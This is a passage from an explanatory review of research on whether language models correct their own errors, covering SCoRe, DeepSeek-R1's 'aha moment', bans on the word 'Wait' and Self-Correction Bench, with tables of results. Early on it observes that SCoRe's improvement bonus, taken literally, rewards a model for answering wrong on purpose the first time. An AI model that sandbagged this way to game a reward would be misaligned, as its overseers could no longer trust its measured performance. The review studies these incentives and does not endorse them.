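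Plain reinforcement learning over two attempts had a similar problem. A model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and repeating it, without learning to correct anything.

The team's method, SCoRe, avoids this with two training stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model. The model can't raise its reward by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage, both answers count, and there is a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers, the total reward is

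$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

leaving out a term that limits drift. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. Taken literally, this rule pays the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since first-attempt accuracy rose to 60%, close to the 61.8% that ordinary training on single attempts produced.

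Kumar and colleagues report corrections as shares of all problems. Converted into the error correction rate $c$ and error introduction rate $i$, their results on MATH are:

| Training | First answer | Second answer | $c$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
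| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Before training, review lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, review raised it by 4.4 points, which gives the paper's main result, a gain of 15.6 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so on MATH the model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. This is still valuable because a review helps only when initial accuracy is below $c/(c+i)$, and training raised that threshold from about 24% to 86%.

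Repair results were better in programming. The team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval, without showing it the tests. Its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It fixed about 32% of its wrong programs, compared with 17% before the training.

Revising answers with SCoRe also improves accuracy more than sampling additional answers does, a comparison missing from much earlier work. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 first answers and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

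The row for ordinary reinforcement learning counts against the simplest version of the view. Rewarding right answers produced the best first attempts, but reviewing them still lowered accuracy, so that reward alone did not teach the model to review a finished answer. But the model wrote worked solutions rather than long deliberations, so the experiment doesn't show what the same reward does within a long reasoning trace.

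### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

Guo and colleagues supplied that evidence in January 2025. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text), with rewards for right answers and correct formatting but no example solutions. Over 10,400 updates, the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 problems. Its responses grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. On the hardest level of MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while on the easier levels it soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there.

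The researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". These words became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. They call this change an "aha moment", after a trace in which the model's output contains that phrase partway through some algebra.

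The word counts are weaker evidence of self-correction than they appear, because the list includes "but" and "however", and longer responses would contain more of these words anyway. The team also doubled the maximum response length at update 8,200 and reports that this made both length and accuracy jump, so the higher limit may explain some of the late spike in "wait". In the famous trace, the algebra shown before the interruption is correct, and the model begins by redoing it. Other researchers doubt that such moments matter much. The rise in accuracy is well supported, but the paper doesn't measure how much of it came from correcting errors and how much from making fewer of them.

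The released model, DeepSeek-R1, was first trained to imitate thousands of examples of reasoning written in a readable, conversational style. It then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, with more imitation training in between. The team then trained smaller models to imitate about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces with correct answers. Imitation can therefore teach a model to reconsider, as long as the examples include reconsidering.

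The gains carried over poorly to software work. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a single-pass model built on the same base. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects, R1 scored 49.2% against DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes too long. R1 also couldn't use tools. At that point, reasoning training had given models a lot of practice at checking their math but very little at checking their actions in a codebase.

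### Do base models already reflect?

Critics of the "aha moment" argue that reinforcement learning didn't teach models anything new, because base models already sometimes check their work and backtrack.

There is good evidence for the premise. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's own paper, which reports that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned some habits of reasoning from those answers.

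Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much a model's initial habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They gave two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked from failed approaches, while Llama hardly did either.

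The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of the missing habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right ones, so Llama was evidently not just learning how to solve the puzzles. Extra room to write did not explain the gain alone either, since Llama scored only 30 to 35% when primed with meaningless placeholder text of the same length.

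This result supports both sides. The critics are right that reinforcement learning doesn't create the habit, since it can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. But it strengthens the habit considerably. When the examples included four habits, training strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two (setting subgoals and working backwards from the target), which suggests that it favours the habits that help in this game.

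Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Early in training, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures, so a count of correction words would miss these later checks.

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to search solutions to competition maths problems for cases in which a model started down a wrong path, recognised the error, changed course and reached the right answer. They found 22 cases in 4,800 attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base, and 755 cases for Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model from the same family.

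It is harder to establish whether the extra reflection is useful. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 800 of each model's own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, which was trained on R1's traces, fell from 80% to 43.3%. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so that drop is from five right answers to one. The instruction probably also made the solutions shorter, so the models may have lost useful working as well as expressions of doubt. Still, the first drop is hard to explain if expressing doubt does nothing to help models solve problems.

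The critics' objection therefore matters more for explaining where self-correction comes from than for judging whether it is useful in practice. Users can't rely on a model to correct itself if it does so in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

### Correcting on evidence and correcting on doubt

In their March 2026 study, Kim and colleagues mainly aimed to separate two triggers for correction. Reactive correction follows a visible sign of error, such as a negative length or a result that contradicts the question. In proactive correction, the model returns to a step only because it is uncertain about it.

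In one school maths problem, a custodian has five days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, working eight hours a day. A model that divides the 20 hours of cleaning by one eight-hour day, rather than all five, gets 250%, an impossible share of his working time that can prompt a reactive correction. With only 20 classrooms, the same mistake would give 62.5%, which looks reasonable, so only a proactive check would catch it.

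| Model | Corrections found | Of these, proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 22 | 3 (13.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 25 | 2 (8.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44 | 9 (20.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 755 | 179 (23.7%) |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 622 | 138 (22.2%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, reasoning | 731 | 256 (35.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, reasoning | 680 | 209 (30.7%) |

GPT-5 found only 16 proactive corrections across all six single-pass models in the study, so these models almost never made them. But they rarely made reactive corrections either. The proactive share in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not far below that in Qwen3-8B, although the Qwen2.5-Math-7B share is based on nine cases. The data are clearer evidence of a large increase in both kinds of correction than of a new kind appearing.

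It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning itself contributed to this, because the two DeepSeek models in the table learned by imitating traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

The counts include only attempts that ended with the right answer. They exclude cases in which a model noticed an error and still failed, or doubted a correct step and abandoned it. So they can't be used to calculate an error correction rate or an error introduction rate, and any number of harmful changes might have occurred alongside the 755 corrections.

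In a separate check, Kim and colleagues sampled 80 responses from each reasoning model and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning had gone wrong when the model expressed doubt. It had in 24.4% of cases on average, and in 20.5% for Qwen3-8B, so about three in four doubts were false alarms. The researchers argue that unreliable doubt is better than none. This is reasonable if the model rechecks the step, finds it correct and moves on, since that only wastes some text. But if the model rewrites the step instead, it can replace correct reasoning with an error.

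The distinction is useful for agents even though all the data come from mathematics. The agent that edited the leftover settings file saw no contradiction, because its own test passed. Only proactive doubt would have led it to ask which file the program loads. Kim and colleagues suggest that doubt serves a somewhat different purpose in such settings. A tool result can expose an error that the model would never find by thinking, but the model has to be unsure enough to call the tool.

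### What extra written steps make possible

A more theoretical argument for reasoning models is that writing out intermediate tokens allows more serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. A language model processes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces a token. Each token it writes is then fed back in as input, which lets the model continue from an intermediate result. A model with 60 layers can complete at most about 60 dependent steps in one pass, but up to about 60,000 while writing 1,000 tokens.

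Self-correction requires checking, which is itself a calculation. If a check needs more dependent steps than the model's layers allow, a model that must answer immediately can't carry it out, however well it was trained.

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words, and asking for the sum of their numbers. They looked for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even very large single-pass models failed on lists of more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of four. DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100 words. Of the models available in 2025, GPT-5 did best, with 2,176.

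As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a model could in theory add many numbers in parallel, so this isn't a pure test of the limit on depth. Prompting single-pass models to write out their steps also helped them considerably. The argument from serial computation therefore supports written reasoning in general, and supports reasoning models only to the extent that training makes them write more and use the steps better.

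The argument shows only that a model can carry out longer checks, not that it will do so or notice what they reveal. In one attempt that Kim and colleagues print, Qwen3-8B-Base was looking for the smallest sphere that could hold certain boxes. It wrote down an identity, remarked that it lacked one of the quantities and needed another approach, and then wrote down the same identity again. It was still doing this at step 245, although it had plenty of serial computation available. The placeholder text in the Countdown experiment provides better-controlled evidence of the same problem, since length without checking brought no benefit.

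### Training the correction of single steps

If capacity doesn't guarantee that a model notices its errors, developers can try to train it to notice them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) does this one step at a time. Its method trains the model on pairs of texts, making the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one.

In the first stage, the model sees the correct beginning of a solution and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the wrong step is already on the page. The model learns to prefer a continuation $c^+$, which flags the error and gives the right step, to a continuation $s^-$, which builds on the mistake. If $h$ stands for everything written so far, including the wrong step, the training minimises

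$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(c^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid h)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy for comparison, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This comes close to directly implementing the view's central idea, because it rewards the model specifically for what it does after a bad step.

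The gains were small. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of the errors raised the gains to 1.4 and 0.9. Most of the improvement on MATH came from the first stage, which doesn't teach correction and added an average of 0.9 points by itself. Without the first stage, the second can lower accuracy, as it did for one model whose MATH score fell from 53.9% to 53.1% after correction training alone.

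The results may be modest because all seven models were trained on the same collection of wrong steps, so most of them were learning to correct mistakes they hadn't made. Kumar and colleagues had found that skill at fixing stored mistakes transfers poorly to fixing a model's own mistakes.

The Llama-3.1-8B results are the most informative because they include how many errors the model caught. After the step-level training, it flagged only 33% of its wrong steps, or 36% with GPT-4o's explanations. It flagged 50% and 55% after training with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R. Yet the LEMMA and S²R versions scored 48.5% and 48.7% on MATH, below the original model's 50.4%, while the step-level versions scored 51.0% and 51.7%. Catching more errors evidently doesn't help if the model also flags too many correct steps or fixes the errors badly.

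Applying this method to agents would require examples of wrong actions paired with better ones. These are easy to collect in school mathematics, where each problem has a known answer, but harder to collect for actions like opening the leftover settings file, which looks sensible at the time.

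## The case that written reconsideration seldom changes the answer

A reasoning model that writes "Wait, let me reconsider" usually goes on to give the answer it already had. On the third view, this text is mostly confirmation, or else a sign that the attempt is going badly, and reasoning models score well because their first attempts are good. Reasoning training still works on this view, but moments like DeepSeek-R1's "aha moment" don't explain much of the gain.

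### How often reflection changes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight open reasoning models do after reaching an answer, using 3,427 attempts at maths problems from each model. Another language model marked every line of a reasoning trace that stated a possible final answer, and people agreed with 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The study counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

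Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These counts understate how useful reflection is, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. The share of wrong first answers that the model later fixed is a more informative measure. One of the team's experiments allows a rough estimate of this share. In it, a small detector monitored Qwen3-8B's output and ended the deliberation as soon as a first answer appeared.

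| Problems | Stopped at first answer | Full deliberation | Share of errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the previous two and is net of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. On Math500, continuing removed more than half of the remaining errors but doubled the number of tokens. The detector probably mistook some intermediate results for answers and stopped the model too early, so these shares are likely somewhat too high. Even so, a model that rarely changes its answer can still fix a worthwhile share of its errors.

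The training results are better evidence for this view. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after each of the first six answers and fine-tuned two single-pass models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3. Two other models showed the same pattern under reinforcement learning. One gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, and the other gained 4.6 and 0.3.

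The team also tried to teach correction directly by raising the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from zero to 100%, but this made no difference. After a trained model wrote a wrong answer, the chance that its next answer would be right stayed at about 4 to 6%.

However, "first try" is a slightly misleading name for what the study measured. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B used about 17,700 tokens when the detector stopped it at its first answer, compared with 23,000 when it ran to the end. Any approach it dropped or sum it redid within those 17,700 tokens counted as part of the first try, so the method can't distinguish a model that makes fewer mistakes from one that fixes them before answering.

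*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace support or contradict each other, gives some evidence that models do fix mistakes along the way. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of right steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the corrected steps led to the right final answer more often than the originals did (20% against 5%). Most of the overruled steps had already been right, which fits the high rate of false alarms that Kim and colleagues found.

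### A million traces and very few "aha" moments

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, including before the first answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with reinforcement learning and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how random the output is. The smallest model was tested on 500 maths problems (MATH-500), 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them. The two larger models were tested only on the maths problems. The experiments produced over a million traces.

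The researchers define an "aha" moment by three conditions. For a problem $q$ and checkpoint $k$, let $P_k$ be a probability over the model's attempts at that checkpoint, and let $S = 1$ mean that an attempt contains a shift in reasoning:

1. Prior failure: $P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1$ at every earlier checkpoint $i$.
2. Prior stability: $P_i(S = 1 \mid q) < \delta_2$ at every earlier checkpoint.
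3. Gain: $P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, S = 1) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$.

Each threshold is usually 1/8. With eight attempts per checkpoint, the first two conditions then require that the model has never solved the problem before and has never shifted while attempting it. The detector flagged 1.79% of samples.

This definition fits a sudden insight during training but leaves out ordinary self-correction. A model that already solves a problem half the time can never qualify, even if it sometimes does so by catching a slip. The simpler count of shifts is therefore more relevant to self-correction. A shift required both a phrase such as "wait" or "I was wrong" and a real change of course, such as a switch to another method. GPT-4o judged whether the change was real, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. By this measure, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift. The smallest model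 was right in 2.57% of its traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without.

### Why lower accuracy does not show that shifts do harm

Models are more likely to change course on hard problems and also more likely to fail on them, so traces with these shifts would be less accurate even if every shift helped. This effect is extreme in the pooled figures, where about 83% of the smallest model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved with or without a shift.

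The maths results avoid that flaw but still mix easy questions with hard ones. Accuracy was 14.4% in traces with a shift and 32.7% in those without, a gap of 18.4 points. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression to compare attempts at the same question, the gap fell to 8.3 points, so differences between questions explained more than half of it. On the crosswords, traces with shifts were 10.5 points more accurate, but the same adjustment cut that difference to about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

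The remaining 8.3 points don't show that shifts do harm either, because attempts at the same problem also differ. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it makes no mistakes and gets the right answer. In the other 20 it makes an early mistake. It shifts its reasoning in ten of those, which rescues three answers, and the other 17 attempts fail. Accuracy is then 30% with a shift (3 of 10) and 89% without (80 of 90). Attempts with a shift are 59 points less accurate, even though the shifts rescued three answers and spoiled none.

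If shifts are mainly a symptom of trouble, the gap between traces with and without them should be smaller among attempts that are all going badly. The study's results on uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, fit this explanation. The gap was 7.4 points among the most uncertain fifth of the maths traces, compared with 22.9 among the rest. After adjustment for the problem, the effect in the uncertain group was indistinguishable from zero. The paper fairly calls shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", but its claim that they are generally harmful goes beyond the data.

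It is also doubtful how far the results from these models apply to reasoning models. They had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and training raised their maths scores only modestly, from 31% to 35% for the smallest and from 40.2% to 48.4% for Llama. The maths prompt limited each response to 750 tokens, whereas Qwen3-8B averages over 4,000 on such problems when it deliberates. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found shifts in about 5% of its maths traces. But R1 scored only about 54% on problems where, according to Kang and colleagues, the best models exceed 95%. Something in the set-up, perhaps the length limit, probably stopped R1 from deliberating as it normally does.

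### Triggering reconsideration from outside

An intervention avoids the confound because the experimenter decides when the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had each model answer once, then queried it again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by an average of 8.41 points across all the maths traces. The gain was larger where the model was uncertain, and the abstract links the benefit to high uncertainty.

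The paper's counts of changed answers also yield an error correction rate $c$ and an error introduction rate $i$:

| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | $c$ | $i$ | Second pass helps below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
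| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

In the main result, the model made right answers wrong at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because two thirds of its answers were wrong to begin with. Llama corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate but made more right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Some of the gains may also have come from the extra 750 tokens rather than the instruction to reconsider. Only Qwen2.5-7B shows much sign of distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

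*Reasoning Shift* (2026) added "Wait, let's check everything again." to finished reasoning traces on olympiad problems, and both models it tested then gave more accurate answers. The traces had room for improvement because a long prompt had led the models to reason less than usual.

Asking a model to reconsider can also change its wording without improving its accuracy. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. When they asked it to consider alternatives, phrases such as "let me reconsider" became 2.4 times as common, but accuracy did not improve. The original Qwen3-8B had used such phrases in every trace while getting 1.2% of the reactions right. After training on a stronger model's explanations, which rarely contained them, it used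 them in 13% of traces and got 31% right. The number of such phrases is therefore a poor measure of competence, though the comparison doesn't show that backtracking is bad, because the training also taught the model chemistry.

### Banning "Wait"

If writing "Wait" helps a model correct itself, preventing it from writing the word should lower its accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested this by reducing the probability of tokens such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify" to nearly zero at every step.

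| Model | AMC 2023: normal | AMC 2023: words banned | AIME 2025: normal | AIME 2025: words banned | AIME 2025: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% | 95.5% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0% | 96.0% | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% | 96.7% | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

On AIME 2025, the ban shortened the traces by 14 to 31% with no clear loss of accuracy, although the test has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points mean little even over five runs. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating other models' traces, did worse under the ban, losing more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the form of the traces they copied.

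The models still checked their work under the ban. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and substituted its result back into the original equations, but it no longer repeated the same derivation.

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) studied this substitution more closely in two models trained on R1's traces. They banned a longer list of words and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response still contained verification or reconsideration. On GSM8K, the larger model still reflected in almost every case where it had before the ban. In one response, it wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and changed its answer from 170 to the correct 350, all without a banned word. When the researchers only asked the models to avoid the words, "wait" sometimes became more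 common.

The effects on accuracy were mixed. The larger model's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. All responses had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the ban may have helped partly by letting more traces finish. This effect might also explain why Yu and colleagues found no large loss on AIME problems in models trained by imitation, while Wang and colleagues, who allowed 32,768 tokens, found one.

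None of these experiments involved agents, but reading an agent's logs raises the same problem of interpretation. The agent that edited the leftover settings file might write "Wait, let me double-check the value", reopen the same file, see 60 and finish. A count of reflection words would include this as a reconsideration, although the agent had checked nothing relevant, but would miss a far better check, such as running the program and timing a request without comment.

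### Where in the trace the reconsideration falls

Some of the disagreement about "Wait" may come from treating all its uses alike. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at successive points, prompted the model for an answer each time, and measured the probability it gave to the correct one. In successful traces, this probability tends to jump suddenly instead of rising gradually. The researchers call a "wait" before the jump "rethink", and it typically introduces an alternative or extends the argument. They call a "wait" after the jump "recall", and it typically introduces a second look at a result the model has already settled on. The reflections that Kang and colleagues counted came after a first answer, so most were probably of the recall kind.

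A rethink "wait" comes before the jump in the correct answer's probability by definition, so its position doesn't show that it caused the jump. It is more informative to compare two models built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethink "waits", but each one in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. The smaller set of examples was apparently enough to teach s1.1-32B to write "Wait", but not when to write it.

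This study also shows that a simple correlation can mislead. After a paragraph break, the R1-trained model gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended wrong and 15.4% in those that ended right. "Alternatively", "but", "in" and "if" showed the same pattern. Yet when Hwang and colleagues suppressed these five words, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing words more typical of successful traces, such as "therefore", lowered it by only 0.8 points. One would expect this difference if the model used the first group mainly when it was having difficulty. However, that group includes ordinary words like "in" and "if", and suppressing such common words might lower accuracy in any case.

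Timing matters on longer traces too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 AIME problems. The same model scored each line for how strongly it retracted or redid earlier work. On the 2024 problems, with a moderate score threshold for backtracking, at least 93% of the correct traces and nearly all the wrong ones contained some. The first instance typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones.

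Correct and wrong traces differed most clearly near the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4 to 5% of the lines in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21 to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also averaged about 4.7 clusters, in which one backtrack followed another within 500 words, compared with 1.8 or 1.9 in correct traces. The differences were in the same direction in about ten other combinations of model and test. However, these cluster counts are totals for whole traces, and the wrong traces on the 2024 problems were about two and a half times as long (a median of 14,898 words, compared with 5,752), so length probably explains part of the gap. The comparison of the last twentieth allows for length, and wrong traces also started about three times as many clusters there. But both comparisons pool easy and hard problems, so late clusters may simply be a sign that the model couldn't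 solve the problem.

Backtracking is also hard to use as a warning while the model is still working. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a filter that discards a trace if its backtracking so far suggests failure. When applied after 5,000 words on the 2024 problems, the filter discarded 64.6% of the traces. The rest had an accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 73.2% for the full set, so the discarded traces must have been right about 76% of the time. The filter did better after 12,000 words, but so did discarding every trace longer than that.

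### Reversals without any text

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) examines Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can produce an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions.

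Asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The researchers counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes, another then led for at least three, and the model ended on the second. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% it ended on the right answer.

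Reversals went with higher accuracy here, but with lower accuracy in the results on written shifts. Both comparisons are observational, however. If the model usually prefers a tempting wrong answer at first, the cases without a reversal include many in which it kept that answer. The breakdown of abandoned options also adds up to 100% without including the right answer. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, which would be remarkable, or the breakdown leaves those cases out. Nearly half of the reversals ended on a wrong answer.

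The study does show that a network can replace one answer with another without writing any text. In an ordinary reasoning model, then, "Wait" might sometimes appear after the network has already changed its answer, or the answer might change without any such word appearing. But Huginn can repeat its layers as often as needed before it writes a word, while an ordinary model has to write tokens to carry a longer calculation forward. Huginn's ability to correct itself without text therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary model's written deliberation has no effect.

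Wang and colleagues tested that possibility by prompting their models to skip deliberation. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0% for QwQ-32B, from 59.3% to 31.3% for Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, and from 66.7% to 20.0% for Qwen3-32B. QwQ-32B still wrote 8,167 tokens on average, not far short of the 10,548 it wrote with "wait" and similar words banned, but it scored 28 points lower. A tighter token limit may explain part of that difference. Still, deliberation evidently improves accuracy a lot in ways that don't depend on the word "Wait".

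## Whether models cannot find their own errors or do not act on them

A model may leave a mistake in its answer because it lacks the ability to recognise it, or because it has that ability and does not use it. The case for outside feedback mostly rests on the assumption that the ability is missing, while the case for reasoning training rests on the assumption that much of it is already there and that practice brings it out. If the ability is missing, the model needs to be replaced by a stronger one or given an outside check such as a test, whereas different training, or perhaps only a different prompt, could get a model to use an ability it already has.

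Suppose someone copies the settings-file agent's record into a new conversation and asks the model what this other agent did wrong. If the model replies that nobody checked which file the program loads, it already had the knowledge to catch the error. If it approves the work, a better prompt probably won't help, and somebody has to run the program.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, a paper revised in 2026, ran a test like this on short questions. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The material came in three sets:

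- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3
- 1,313 grade-school maths problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had written into the solution
- 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made

Tsui calls the difference between the two placements the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

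On the grade-school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A score of zero means a model does equally well in both cases, and 100% means it corrects users' errors but never its own.

Across 14 open single-pass models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The average accuracies behind that figure were:

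| Problems | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Error in own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain the first row, because the models correctly answer 91% of these questions, such as 1 + 1, when a user gets them wrong.

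The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message, so it can be high even for a model that corrects few errors in either case. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the errors in the harder set when they came from the user and 2% when they were in its own reply, a blind spot of 89%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.7% to 42.7% on the trivial questions, a far larger drop in percentage points but a blind spot of only 57%.

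Some of the blind spot may just be models ending a reply that looks finished. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning, but when its own reply already ends with "The answer is 3", the most natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

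### What brings the correction out

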